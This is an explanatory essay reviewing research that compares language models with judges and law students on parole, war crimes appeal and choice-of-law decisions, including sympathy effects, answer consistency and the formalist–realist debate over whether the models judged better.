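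*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known study of an extralegal factor and one of the most disputed. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero before a meal break, and returned to about 65% afterward. Many people took this as proof that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

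Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Glöckner offered another explanation. Favorable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would mostly issue refusals at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations suggested this could explain a substantial part of the drop in favorable rulings.

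The sharp decline is therefore poor evidence of how much hunger affects judges. A model trained on those rulings could still predict the result from the time since the last break, whichever explanation is right.

### Asking GPT-4o to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o respond to the case as the American judges had. In the original experiment, its affirmance rates differed from theirs by an average of 21 points across the four versions. They tried several new instructions:

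- **Predict a panel:** Asked how many of 25 judges would affirm, GPT-4o answered 18 for three versions and 17 for the other.
- **Consider sympathy:** Told that real judges often consider sympathy, it still showed no significant sympathy effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared.
- **Imitate fictional judges:** After reading Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about a killing, it predicted two votes to affirm, two to reverse and one abstention.
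- **Adopt a philosophy:** Told to apply each of those judges' philosophies itself, it affirmed every time. Both this test and the previous one used the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction.
- **Imagine an experiment:** Told to act as a subject in a social science experiment, it again followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

Posner and Saran consider the panel predictions almost meaningless because the predictions hardly varied. GPT-4o's average prediction of 71% was quite close to the American judges' overall affirmance rate of about 74%, but its predictions missed the differences between the versions. The prompt was also about judges on the tribunal's appeals court, not American federal judges, so the predictions weren't quite the right ones to compare with the American judges' decisions.

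GPT-4o did become more sensitive to sympathy, and also to precedent, when it was told to answer as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been correct. Posner and Saran write that this made it more like a human judge. But by their description, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the judges had been harsher on the unsympathetic one. Unless the description contains a mistake, GPT-4o reacted to the same facts in the opposite direction from the judges.

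### Newer models

The researchers repeated the original test with other models and temperatures. Twelve of the fourteen new combinations were closer to the students than to the judges on average. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1.

Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges but not similar to either. Its affirmance rates differed from the students' by 33 points and from the judges' by 58 to 60 points. A program that always followed the precedent would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed it almost every time. The students reversed only about 40% of convictions when the precedent supported reversal. A poor imitation can also have a relatively small average difference. A program that always affirmed, regardless of the case, would differ from the judges by 22 points, nearly the same as GPT-4o.

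Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did at one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the unsympathetic defendant at one temperature, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the subtle details that made a defendant sympathetic. This is doubtful because those details were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation.

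### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Because American judges don't typically hear war crimes appeals, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and her damages for pain and other non-economic harm come to $750,000. Kansas law, as described in the materials, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

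The answer depends on where she sues. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which state that was, always placing the accident in the other one, and which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

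GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time:

| Court | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, with cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, with cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

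Most of the judges' departures from the expected answer came under the South Dakota standard, which tells judges to weigh several connections, including the place of the injury. Posner and Saran doubt that only one answer was correct under that standard. Under the clearer Wyoming rule, judges gave the expected answer 10 out of 13 times. The 52% therefore doesn't measure how often judges obey the law.

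But discretion doesn't justify all of the departures. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that differed from the expected answer, the judge got the parties' shared home wrong by counting a move after the accident, which is a mistake about when the standard applies. The same mistake accounted for 12 of GPT-4o's 21 errors.

The judges may also have wanted to avoid the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the expected answer for 46% of them, and both Wyoming judges who avoided Kansas law relied on a public policy exception. Judges could want to compensate an injured person fully without liking her, and neither the judges nor any of the models showed a sympathy effect in this experiment. With so few judges, Posner and Saran can't be sure there was a bias against the cap.

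Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, so it always chose the state where both people lived. It would have scored 100% if tested only in South Dakota, even though it was apparently using a shortcut that ignored which court had the case.

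A score of 100% shows that GPT-5 can apply these doctrines reliably, but it also makes small biases hard to detect. If the model strongly favored the expected answer, sympathy could have changed its confidence without changing any decision. A harder case might give a different result.

Other researchers have found much less consistency. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose study Posner and Saran summarize, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when the researchers repeated them word for word, even at a temperature of zero. Choi (forthcoming 2027) found that models were very sensitive to phrasing and often disagreed with each other. Posner and Saran changed their own prompt to tell GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and got the same 100% result. This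 is good evidence that GPT-5's answers are stable in one car accident case, but they could still be unstable in closer disputes.

### Did the model judge better or worse?

Legal formalists think judges should decide by applying legal rules and precedents, even when they dislike the result. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and many realists think some of this is desirable. By the formalist standard, GPT-5 did better than the judges in the accident case, and GPT-4o did better than the judges in the war crimes appeal, though it affirmed too readily.

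Posner and Saran lean against calling GPT-4o the better judge. They argue that because it decided like students, calling it better would imply that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because the experiment tested only one legal question, and students could be better at putting a defendant's character aside but worse at most other parts of a judge's job.

Research on bail gives formalists a stronger argument. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that decisions based on a statistical model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the offense. A realist can reply that the judges were correcting a statute that ignored legitimate concerns, but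 they jailed some people unnecessarily as a result.

The realist defense seems stronger for the damages cap than for the war crimes appeal. The cap would leave a severely injured woman with a third of the award, and the South Dakota standard gives judges some discretion to avoid it. Remorse after a war has little to do with whether the law of aiding and abetting requires specific direction. A court could consider remorse at sentencing instead.

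Even if judges are right to depart from the rules sometimes, it is unclear how a model could learn when to do so. Posner and Saran suspect that language models learn from their training text the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law. A model that had learned how these judges actually behave would be useful for forecasting, but if it served as a judge, its rulings would have to reflect sympathy while its written reasons mentioned only the law. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge.
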